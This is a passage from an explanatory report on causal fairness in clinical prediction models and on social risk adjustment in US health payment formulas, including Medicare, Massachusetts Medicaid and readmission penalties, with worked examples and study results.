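| Heart attack | Resampling | 0.809 | +0.007 | 0.107 |
| Heart attack | Greedy selection | 0.757 | −0.005 | 0.074 |
| Heart attack | Without the inputs that differ most | 0.695 | −0.006 | 0.027 |
| Lupus | Ordinary | 0.625 | −0.038 | 0.012 |
| Lupus | Without race and gender | 0.726 | −0.089 | 0.010 |
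| Lupus | Resampling | 0.699 | −0.022 | 0.008 |
| Lupus | Without the inputs that differ most | 0.680 | −0.009 | 0.008 |
| Diabetes | Ordinary | 0.723 | +0.033 | 0.059 |
| Diabetes | Resampling | 0.743 | +0.020 | 0.041 |
| Diabetes | Penalty on all effects | 0.689 | −0.011 | 0.009 |
| Schizophrenia | Ordinary | 0.759 | +0.120 | 0.015 |
| Schizophrenia | Without race and gender | 0.756 | +0.014 | 0.037 |
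| Schizophrenia | Greedy selection | 0.758 | −0.004 | 0.040 |
| Schizophrenia | Penalty on indirect effect only | 0.755 | +0.177 | 0.025 |

For heart attacks, resampling removed the direct effect with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of the indirect effect remained. Reducing the indirect effect to 0.027 lowered the AUROC to 0.695. The two-group example has the same pattern.

For lupus, leaving out race and gender more than doubled the direct effect, from −0.038 to −0.089, even though a model without gender as an input cannot use gender directly. This is probably because the estimate includes any effect that does not pass through the clinical variables the researchers kept, and the model may have inferred gender from the variables they set aside. The accuracy figures for lupus are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.565 to 0.678 for the ordinary model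 and from 0.662 to 0.794 for the one without race and gender.

For diabetes, removing both targeted effects lowered the AUROC to 0.689, compared with 0.743 for the most accurate model. Calling an effect removed means only that its confidence interval includes zero. For the direct effect, that interval runs from −0.029 to +0.035, which also includes the ordinary model's estimate of +0.033. The penalty may therefore have reduced the direct effect by less than the estimate of −0.011 suggests.

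Schizophrenia was the easiest case. Greedy selection removed the direct effect and barely changed the AUROC, and leaving out race and gender did almost as well. But penalising only the indirect effect increased the direct effect to 0.177. The confounded effect was harder to reduce than the direct effect. Greedy selection moved it only from −0.069 to −0.063, and the method that reduced it to −0.042 lowered the AUROC to 0.698.

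No method was best for every disease, and methods designed for causal fairness did not always perform better than simply removing inputs. Kashyap and colleagues therefore recommend trying both. Model builders also need to re-estimate all the effects after training, including those the training did not target.

### Are visit counts a confounder?

Visit counts are a doubtful confounder because group membership may affect how often people see a doctor. Kashyap and colleagues themselves write in their introduction that unequal access to health care and unequal trust in it can lead to unequal use.

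The classification affects what the training removes. For heart attacks and diabetes, the researchers targeted the direct and indirect effects but not the confounded effect. A model that meets those targets can still give a patient a lower score because she rarely sees a doctor. If the researchers had classed visits as a mediator, the target for the indirect effect would have covered this pathway.

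The diagram has some justification, because visits also reflect social conditions that group membership did not cause, and a fixed template makes it practical to check many diseases. Kashyap and colleagues also made the confounded effect a secondary target for schizophrenia because it might reflect unequal use of health care. But a builder who follows the template without considering unequal use may overlook the problem. It would be safer to train the model under both classifications and compare which patients each version selects.

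Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tested how much the choice of diagram matters, using records of 299 people with heart failure. An expert helped draw one diagram, and an algorithm inferred another from the data. Every mediator in the expert's diagram except ejection fraction was a confounder in the algorithm's. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% with the expert's diagram and +3.2% with the algorithm's, but the estimates were so uncertain that the change of sign could be due to chance.

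These algorithms cannot yet replace medical knowledge. The four that Nagesh and colleagues tried found only 6 to 10 of the 27 links in the expert's diagram. That diagram could contain errors too, since it relied on one expert and published research.

### When an unfair pathway leads to real illness

Unfair causes can still raise a person's actual risk. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers this objection to counterfactual fairness, a rule he helped develop. If local prejudice makes a business more likely to fail, a counterfactually fair score ignores that effect, so the owner may get a loan and then struggle to repay it.

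Silva replies that a higher risk of failure does not make failure certain. A lender could use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and fair scores to rank the other applicants. Governments or charities could also bear some of the cost if a business fails.

This reply works less well for a care programme. Ignoring a disadvantage helps the business owner get the loan, but it harms a patient who loses a place in the programme because their score is lower. In the two-group example, most people would consider housing discrimination unfair, but the model that ignores its effect gives everyone a score of 30.5%, so the hospital can no longer identify the 800 people with unstable housing. Removing only the direct effect also causes a problem, because it puts the scores of everyone in B 2.5 points below their real risk. If the direct effect comes from poor medical care, the hospital would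 be underestimating the needs of patients it has already treated badly.

Something similar may have happened in the diabetes results. Kashyap and colleagues interpret the direct effect in the data as overdiagnosis of Black patients, but they also cite research showing that diabetes is more common among Black Americans, probably because of socioeconomic disadvantage. If the higher rate is real, the trained model's predictions fail to reflect it, because being Black had a slightly negative correlation with a positive prediction (−0.016, 95% confidence interval −0.025 to −0.007) after the penalty removed both targeted effects.

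The case for removing a pathway is stronger when it makes a diagnosis more likely without making the illness more likely. Kashyap and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients because they interpret their mood symptoms differently. A model that copies this error could expose more Black patients to unnecessary treatment. Testing the model against recorded diagnoses will also be misleading, because a model that correctly ignored the overdiagnosis would appear less accurate.

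In an experiment that the researchers cite, clinicians were less likely to diagnose lupus in men than in women with identical symptoms. But lupus is also much more common in women, so a model builder who removed the whole direct effect of gender would remove a real difference in risk along with the bias.

This kind of training also cannot recover illnesses that doctors never diagnosed. In the earlier example, missed diagnoses made the two groups look equally healthy, so an analyst would find no group effect to remove. Builders therefore need to check the label before they consider restricting any pathways.

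### Fair decisions that everyone would want to change

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, raise a more general objection. They study how to allocate a limited number of places, using college admissions as their example. Their decision-makers all want admitted students to graduate, and they differ in how much weight they give diversity, though none opposes it. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that every decision-maker prefers.

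The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants. In the simulation, race affected educational opportunities, which affected both academic preparation and test scores. For each causal fairness rule they tested, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness, some other policy admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

They then proved that this is almost always true of several such rules, under mild mathematical conditions. An efficient policy sets a cut-off for each group and admits the applicants above it. Part of a fairness rule determines how the groups' cut-offs must relate to each other, and the number of places then fixes their values. The policy can therefore satisfy the rest of the rule only by coincidence.

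Counterfactual fairness had an even stronger effect in the simulation. It forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test scores.

The original two-group example shows how this can happen. Suppose that discrimination explains all of the difference in housing and harms only people in B. Of the 800 well-housed people in A, 400 would then have unstable housing if they belonged to B. Everyone in A who already has unstable housing would still have it in B, and everyone in B with stable housing would still have it in A. For decisions, the rule requires each person's chance of a place to equal the average chance that similar people would have in the other group. It follows that:

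1. People with unstable housing must have the same chance in both groups, because those in A would also have unstable housing in B.
2. People with stable housing must have the same chance in both groups, because those in B would also have stable housing in A.
3. Half of the well-housed people in A would have unstable housing in B, so their chance must be the average of the two.

`chance with stable housing = ½ × chance with stable housing + ½ × chance with unstable housing`

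This equation holds only if the two chances are equal, so the hospital has to hold a lottery. On average, a lottery for 800 places gives 400 to group B and reaches 224 of the 560 people who will fall ill. The housing model gives 600 places to group B and reaches 320 of those people. Anyone who wants the programme to reach more people who will fall ill, and has no objection to helping group B, would choose the housing model.

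The result has exceptions. If belonging to another race would change every applicant's test score by the same amount, a college could satisfy the rule by using a different cut-off for each race. Some versions of path-specific fairness require equality only on average across many people, as Kashyap and colleagues' penalties do. These versions don't force a lottery, though Nilforoshan and colleagues say the resulting policies are typically still dominated. They also protect individuals less, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as in the earlier hiring example.

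Silva answers part of the objection by distinguishing the prediction, which counterfactual fairness restricts, from the aims of the institution that uses it. The institution can pursue other aims as well, such as a minimum number of students from a particular background. A hospital could likewise reserve places for group B, but it still could not tell which people in B need help most, because the fair score would still leave out information about illness.

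One could also reject the assumption that only results matter, and think it wrong to let the effects of discrimination influence a decision even if everyone gets a better result that way. This view is easier to defend for punishments or college admissions than for medical care, where ignoring the effects of discrimination can leave its victims untreated.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have institutions state the results they want, including how to share places between groups, and then choose the policy that best achieves them. This approach still requires causal reasoning, but about the effect of the decision instead of the effect of group membership. A hospital would have the difficult tasks of estimating how much its programme helps different patients and agreeing on how to weigh total benefit against the distribution of places.

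## Deciding how predictions are used and checking the effect

An accurate model can leave a disparity unchanged or widen it, depending on how a hospital or insurer uses the predictions. Payments based on past spending tend to preserve old differences in care. Hospitals also have to decide whether to help the patients at highest risk or those who would benefit most from a programme, who may be different people.

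### Risk and benefit

The benefit of a care programme is the difference between two probabilities of illness:

`benefit = P(ill without the programme | x) − P(ill with the programme | x)`

Records of patients who never joined the programme help estimate only the first probability. To estimate the second, the hospital needs data on similar patients who did join, ideally from a trial that assigned places at random.

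Suppose, as before, that the programme cuts the risk of illness from 20% to 10% for people with stable housing, but only from 40% to 32% for people with unstable housing. The next table shows what happens in the original two-group example if the hospital has 800 places. In the last row, the hospital also provides transport to the clinic. With transport, the programme halves the risk for people with unstable housing too, but each place costs twice as much, so the hospital can afford only 400.

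| Who gets a place | Illnesses prevented | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| People at highest risk (unstable housing) | 64 | 22.4% | 27.2% | 4.8 points |
| People who benefit most (stable housing) | 80 | 18.7% | 29.3% | 10.7 points |
| People with unstable housing, with transport | 80 | 22% | 26% | 4 points |

The hospital uses the same accurate risk scores in every row. Ranking people by benefit prevents 16 more illnesses than ranking them by risk, but it widens the gap between the groups. Changing the programme prevents as many illnesses and narrows the gap. But if transport tripled the cost of a place, the hospital could afford only about 267 places and would prevent about 53 illnesses.

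Past outcomes can also mislead a hospital after a programme has succeeded. Suppose all 800 people with unstable housing get places with transport, and their rate of illness falls from 40% to 20%. A model retrained on the new records scores them at 20%, below the hospital's 30% cut-off. If the hospital then withdraws their places, their risk returns to 40%. To avoid this, the builder has to record who was in the programme and predict their risk without it.

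### Payments based on past spending

Many US insurers receive a fixed yearly payment for each member instead of a fee for each service. Accountable care organisations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care, often work within a similar budget. A risk-adjustment formula raises the amount for people with higher predicted costs. *Fair regression for health care spending* explains that if the formula underestimates a group's spending, insurers lose money on that group, and there is evidence that they respond by adjusting the drugs and services they offer.

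Accurate predictions of spending remove that incentive, but they also build past differences in care into future payments. Suppose people in groups A and B with the same diagnoses need care costing $10,000 a year. People in A get all of it, but barriers such as poor transport limit people in B to $8,000 worth. If the groups are the same size, insurers receive $9,000 per person under a formula based on diagnoses alone. Adding group as an input makes the formula more accurate, and insurers then receive $10,000 for each person in A and $8,000 for each person in B. They lose $1,000 per person in B that they could have used to improve that group's care.

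*Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in Medicare claims from 2012 to 2017. *Adding Social Factors to Risk Adjustment Not Enough to Reach Health Equity* (McNulty, 2023) reports that, among people of the same age, sex, diagnoses and county, Medicare spent $574 less a year on Black patients than on White patients, and $1,462 less on Hispanic patients.

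Medicare's formula does not use race, so it predicts the same spending for people who are alike in other ways. On average, its predictions are $198 below actual spending for White patients, $376 above for Black patients, and $1,264 above for Hispanic patients. Yet Black and Hispanic patients reported worse physical and mental health and more difficulty with daily activities, so the lower spending on them probably reflects less care rather than less need.

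This formula overpredicted spending on Black and Hispanic patients, so an ACO or insurer paid by it has a financial reason to attract them. Adding race would make the formula more accurate but remove that reason. McWilliams and colleagues conclude that adding social risk factors as predictors of spending may be counterproductive or accomplish little. They want payments for historically disadvantaged groups to exceed current spending on those groups. Leaving race out only partly achieves this, because the formula overpredicted spending by less for people with less education and for communities with many Black, Hispanic or less-educated residents.

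An insurer that receives $376 more than it spends on a patient can keep the difference, so extra money does not guarantee extra care. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) note in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* that disparities in access and use persist among members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays by formula.

*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes Franklin, an algorithm trained to predict one-year costs from the same data as Medicare's formula. Such a model may price medical conditions more accurately, but it has the same weakness as the algorithm described earlier that was trained on costs and used to choose patients.

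### The Massachusetts formula

Massachusetts took the opposite approach and added social conditions to its Medicaid formula in October 2016. Ash, Mick and colleagues (2017), in *Social Determinants of Health in Managed Care Payment Formulas*, built the new version from the records of 357,660 members. The old formula used only age, sex and diagnoses. The new one works roughly like this:

`payment = amount for age and sex + $3,582 × illness score + $596 if housing is unstable + $46 × neighbourhood stress + amounts for disability, mental illness and drug use`

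Housing counts as unstable if a person had at least three addresses in a year or a diagnosis code for homelessness. The neighbourhood stress score combines seven census measures, including poverty, unemployment and car ownership. One unit of the score is one standard deviation.

The new formula explained 57.2% of the variation in spending, compared with 53.5% for the old one. Housing and neighbourhood probably contributed little to this gain, because the new formula also added much larger amounts for other factors, such as $14,817 for being a client of the state's mental health department. The new formula corrected the old one's underpayment for these clients, whose actual costs were 1.72 times the predicted amount, and its underpayment of about 2% for people in the most stressed fifth of neighbourhoods.

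The new formula underpaid for homeless people by more than the old one did. People with a homelessness code cost $35,044 a year on average. The old formula would have paid about $31,600 for each of them, and the new one about $28,000. Ash and colleagues give the example of a homeless woman of 40 with an illness score of 3 and a neighbourhood score of 2. The new formula pays $11,733 for her (299 + 3 × 3,582 + 596 + 2 × 46). The old one paid $5,157 per unit of illness, or $15,471. Homeless people tend to be very ill, so the $596 added for housing did not make up for the lower payment per unit of illness.

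The data would have supported a larger sum for homelessness. The diagnosis code was associated with about $7,000 in extra costs, frequent moves with about $600, and a homelessness flag in state records with almost nothing. Ash and colleagues did not want to attach $7,000 to a code that staff used rarely and inconsistently, partly because insurers might start using it to raise the payments they received. They chose the smaller amount for everyone with unstable housing and hoped this would encourage better coding.

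*Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* (Alcusky, Mick and colleagues, 2023) describes how a later version of the formula fixed the problem. Since January 2020, the extra payment for housing has risen with the illness score for people who also have a mental illness or drug problem. In 2017 data, actual costs for people with a homelessness code were 1.20 times the amount predicted by the original formula, but 0.99 times the amount predicted by the new one. Overall accuracy also improved, mainly because of better scores for diagnoses and prescriptions.

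The designers of these formulas also gave up some accuracy on purpose. Members whose address could not be mapped cost about $90 less than expected, but the designers refused to cut payments for them. Later versions add money for stressed neighbourhoods and never subtract it for comfortable ones. Alcusky and colleagues say that if a social risk factor predicts lower spending, a state can replace the negative amount with a positive one, because the lower spending almost certainly reflects too little care.

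Alcusky and colleagues suggest that social risk raises spending in Massachusetts because the state is unusually willing to treat poor people's health problems fully. They also calculated costs at standard prices, so that expensive hospitals in wealthy areas did not make better-off patients look needier. Black members' actual costs were 4% below the predicted amount, so payments for them were not too low relative to past spending. *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients* reports the same 4% difference for a separate Massachusetts formula that covers primary care. But payments that match or exceed past spending may still be too low to meet people's needs.

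### Why social data explain so little spending

In *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators*, Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues (2020) tested whether social data improved spending predictions for more than a million privately insured adults. Their machine-learning model used age, sex and diagnoses to predict the next year's spending. Adding social measures of each person's zip code changed the share of variation explained from 38.8% to 38.7% and the average error from $6,637 to $6,634.

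The measures had larger effects in some places. In the most unequal areas, the average underpayment fell from $312 to $126 per person. In the areas with the most uninsured people, an underpayment of $516 became an overpayment of $83. However, the confidence intervals with and without social data overlapped in every subgroup, and overpayments increased slightly in four subgroups that the original model had not clearly underpaid.

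Bailey's *Community-Level Social Risk Adjustment Did Not Address Payment Disparities* found an even weaker relationship among 61,469 Medicare Advantage members. A deprivation index for each member's immediate neighbourhood explained only 0.02% of the variation in spending. Each extra point on the index was associated with $8.77 more spending a year before adjusting for demographic and clinical characteristics, but $11.08 less after adjusting for them.

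According to the researchers, deprived areas contain more people with high medical costs, so the index reflects illness until the formula accounts for it, and then mainly reflects barriers to care. Adding the index to the formula therefore lowered predicted spending for Black members and for people in deprived areas. The payment would be about $554 lower for someone whose area is 50 points more deprived than another person's. This result may not apply to Medicaid, since *Area-Level Socioeconomic Disadvantage and Health Care Spending*, a review of such studies, found none that focused only on Medicaid members.

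Social conditions can still be important despite the 0.02% figure. *Social Determinants of Health and Geographic Variation in Medicare per Beneficiary Spending* found that social conditions alone accounted for $1,428 (37.7%) of the $3,785 difference between the highest- and lowest-spending fifths of counties. Individual spending varies widely because of events such as accidents and cancer, and averaging over a county removes most of that variation.

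In the earlier example of two districts, 31% of people fall ill in the north and 25% in the south. A person's district explains less than 0.5% of the variation in illness between individuals, but housing explains the whole 6-point difference between the districts. A measure can therefore be nearly useless for predicting one person's costs and still be useful for deciding which district needs more money.

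### Paying more than past spending

Reitsma and colleagues tested ways to raise payments for particular groups without making the payment formula much less accurate. They used the records of 4.4 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over and started with a formula like Medicare's. To set targets, they estimated how much Medicare would have spent on people in each minority group if those people had used care the way similar White patients did.

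| Group | Predicted minus actual spending, ordinary formula | Extra payment needed to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −$448 | $300 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | +$1,513 | $604 |
| Black | +$691 | $518 |
| Hispanic | +$1,088 | $513 |

One method adds the extra amount for each member of these groups and subtracts a fixed sum for each White patient, so total spending stays the same. The study's figures imply that this sum is about $68. The other method, constrained regression, changes the amounts attached to medical conditions so that each group's average payment meets its target. It raises payments for conditions that are common in the minority groups, so the finished formula can set insurers' payments without using anyone's race.

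Both methods reduced the share of variation explained, initially 12.7%, by less than 0.1 percentage points and raised the average error by at most $21. Constrained regression also generally directed more money to people in poorer counties. The loss of accuracy is therefore a weak objection to paying more for underserved groups.

The choice of target matters more. The ordinary formula underpays for American Indian and Alaska Native patients by $448, so an extra $300 would still leave payments $148 below actual spending. Reitsma and colleagues estimated these patients' spending if they used care as White patients with the same number of diagnosed conditions do. If doctors have missed some of the American Indian and Alaska Native patients' illnesses, this target is too low. The researchers say policymakers should set the actual targets after wide consultation and further research.

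A formula could instead reward insurers according to patients' health needs. The Donaghue Foundation's *Seeking a (more) perfect approach to social risk adjustment* (2025) proposes basing social adjustments on outcomes such as death instead of spending. This would avoid treating patients who can't get care as if they needed little of it, but deaths are rare, so the estimates would be less certain. Converting a difference in death rates into the cost of preventing it would also be hard.

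### Social adjustments in late 2026

Medicare adjusts some budgets for social conditions but has dropped several related rewards. Its largest accountable care organisation (ACO) scheme, the Shared Savings Program, has 511 ACOs serving 12.6 million people in 2026, according to *2026 Medicare Accountable Care Organization Initiatives Participation Highlights* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Each ACO has a spending target, called a benchmark, and can keep part of the savings if it spends less.

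Some ACOs get a higher benchmark based on the share of their patients who also have Medicaid or receive a low-income subsidy for medicines. CMS (2025) kept this adjustment but renamed it from "health equity benchmark adjustment" to "population adjustment". Starting in 2026, it removed a separate equity adjustment to ACOs' quality scores, saying that other scoring rules had made it unnecessary.

In July 2026, CMS (2026) proposed raising the limit on benchmark increases, including the population adjustment, for ACOs with sicker patients. The limit is 5% of average national spending per person. CMS issued the final payment rule for 2027 on 4 November. ACO groups welcomed it but still had questions about benchmarks, as Payerchin (2026) reports in *Accountable care groups welcome final 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*.

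A smaller Medicare scheme, ACO REACH, also uses a deprivation index. The Donaghue Foundation reports that the monthly benchmark can rise by up to $30 (up to $360 a year) for a patient in one of the most disadvantaged areas and fall by $10 for one in a relatively advantaged area. *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities* (Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing such a formula moves money between places, so the choice of index affects who benefits.

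CMS planned to reward Medicare Advantage plans from 2027 for good results among people who have disabilities, have low incomes or are enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid. It renamed the reward from the "Health Equity Index" to "Excellent Health Outcomes for All" (Becker's, *CMS rebrands Medicare Advantage health equity program*). CMS then removed the reward before it took effect and went back to rewarding consistently high performance for all members, according to Hooper Lundy's *CMS Cuts Excellent Health Outcomes for All Reward Program* (2026).

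Several states adjust Medicaid payments for social determinants of health. *Integration of Social Determinants of Health into Medicaid Managed Care Risk Adjustment* (Yi, Milton-Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes adjustments in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Arizona. North Carolina tried a more direct approach in 2022, with a pilot that paid for housing support, food and transport.

Yi and colleagues also simulated Medicaid markets with and without social terms in the formula. When they deliberately gave some insurers more members at high social risk, the social terms slightly reduced the variation in insurers' financial results. The effect almost disappeared when they grouped members by simulated networks instead. Their reliance on mainly area data may partly explain why the effects were so small, but a state that adds only area measures to a spending formula will probably not shift much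 money.

### Penalties for hospital readmissions

There is a similar dispute over Medicare's penalties for readmissions. Since 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals by up to 3% if they have more readmissions within 30 days than expected. It adjusts the expected number for patients' ages and illnesses but not their incomes or housing. A patient who cannot afford medicines, or has nobody at home to help, may return even after excellent care.

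*Neighborhood disadvantage and chronic disease management* cites a study in which people from more disadvantaged neighbourhoods were 70% more likely to be readmitted, after adjusting for individual factors. The reason for this is disputed. If life in these neighbourhoods causes the extra readmissions, readmission penalties take money from hospitals for problems they did not create, but if the local hospitals give worse care, adjusting for neighbourhood would excuse it.

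Suppose that, with good care, 15% of better-off patients and 20% of poor patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose also that hospitals everywhere discharge poor patients without enough support, so 25% of them return. A formula fitted to these records treats 25% as normal for poor patients. It rightly allows for the 5 points due to poverty, but it also allows for the 5 points due to inadequate care, so no hospital has a financial reason to do better.

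Comparing poor and better-off patients within the same hospital solves part of this problem. Differences in hospitals' general quality of care affect both groups, so they cancel out. But if every hospital gives its poor patients worse care, the comparison can't separate the effect of that care from the effect of poverty. Irvin and colleagues mention the concern that adjusting for social factors could let worse care persist, but cite research suggesting that it does not necessarily hide differences in hospital quality.

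As a compromise, Medicare compares hospitals that have similar patients. Under a 2016 law, it sorts hospitals into five peer groups by the share of their Medicare inpatients who also have full Medicaid benefits, and compares each hospital with the median of its group. The next table applies this method to six invented hospitals in two peer groups.

| Hospital | Low-income patients | Readmission rate | Worse than the median of all six? | Worse than the median of its peers? |
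|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few | 15% | No | No |
| 2 | Few | 16% | No | No |
| 3 | Few | 18% | No | Yes |
| 4 | Many | 21% | Yes | No |
| 5 | Many | 23% | Yes | No |
| 6 | Many | 26% | Yes | Yes |

In the single comparison, all three hospitals with many low-income patients do badly. In the peer comparison, hospitals 4 and 5 avoid a penalty and hospital 3 gets one. Medicare designed the real change to keep total penalties about the same, so lowering penalties for hospitals with many poor patients raises them for others. The change partly addresses a complaint that Gondi, Joynt Maddox and Wadhera make in *"REACHing" for Equity*, that recent payment models have often moved money away from patients and providers with fewer resources.

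Peer groups change the penalty but not the readmission rate, so the public can still see that hospital 4 has a higher rate than hospital 3. Peer groups cannot show whether a whole group gives poor care, because hospital 5's rate of 23% is the standard for its group even if it is far too high. Hospitals in one group can also differ in ways that Medicaid coverage does not capture, such as how many of their patients are homeless.

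Another option is to pay for improvement within each organisation. *Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care* describes payments to physician groups in Massachusetts for improving equity among their own patients. Adjusting these payments for social risk would make little difference, because the comparisons are within each group. However, some participants said improving equity takes more resources when patients face greater social risks. A group with many poor patients may therefore need money before it can earn the payments.

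### Testing whether a disparity narrows

Most of the payment studies above compare payments with costs, so they cannot show whether a new formula improves health. Alcusky and colleagues say that even the Massachusetts formula's effect on ACOs' success against policy benchmarks needs more study. Medicare's innovation centre has tested and evaluated more than 50 payment models since 2011, but *Changes in Racial Equity Associated With Participation in the Bundled Payments* noted in 2022 that the centre was not required to assess equity in its evaluations.

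The evaluation of the kidney-transplant rules described earlier was more informative, because it measured the change for Black candidates and for others separately. But the policy began everywhere at once, so the researchers had to assume that earlier trends would have continued without it. A hospital introducing a risk model can often avoid that assumption by choosing at random who gets the new system first.

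If a programme has too few places for everyone who qualifies, a lottery among eligible patients provides a fair comparison. If staff cannot easily use two systems side by side, the hospital can randomise whole clinics. In a staged introduction, every clinic eventually gets the model, in random order. Clinics still waiting show what would have happened in the same months without it.

The evaluators then compare the gap in health under the two arrangements:

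`change in gap = (rate in B − rate in A) with the programme − (rate in B − rate in A) without it`

In the first example in this section, choosing patients by risk narrows the gap by 3.2 points, from 8 to 4.8, while choosing them by benefit widens it by 2.7 points, to 10.7. Choosing by benefit prevents more illness overall, so it would look better in a trial that reported only the average result, and readers would not see that the gap had widened.

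Measuring a change in the gap takes many patients. Suppose a trial has equal numbers from each group and uses risk-based selection for half of each group. It needs about 24,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3.2-point reduction in the gap at the 5% significance level. The average rate of illness also falls by 3.2 points, but detecting that takes only about 6,000 patients. A trial that randomises clinics rather than individual patients needs more, because people at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. Several hospitals may have to run one trial together, and they need to record housing or income before it starts so that they can compare patients by these factors as well as by race.

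The evaluators should also choose an outcome that does not change merely because the programme looks for illness. Suppose, as in the earlier example of missed diagnoses, that the true rate of illness among people with unstable housing is 40% but the recorded rate is 20%. The programme reduces the true rate to 32%, and its nurses find every case. The recorded rate then rises from 20% to 32%, so a successful programme appears to have made people sicker. Giving everyone in the trial the same health check, whether or not they got a place in the programme, prevents this error.

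If the gap does not narrow, the hospital needs to find where the process failed by counting how many people in each social group qualified, got an offer, accepted it and completed the programme. Suppose 600 people with unstable housing in group B get offers, but only 150 take part because the nurses telephone during working hours. Retraining the model would not help them, but evening calls might.
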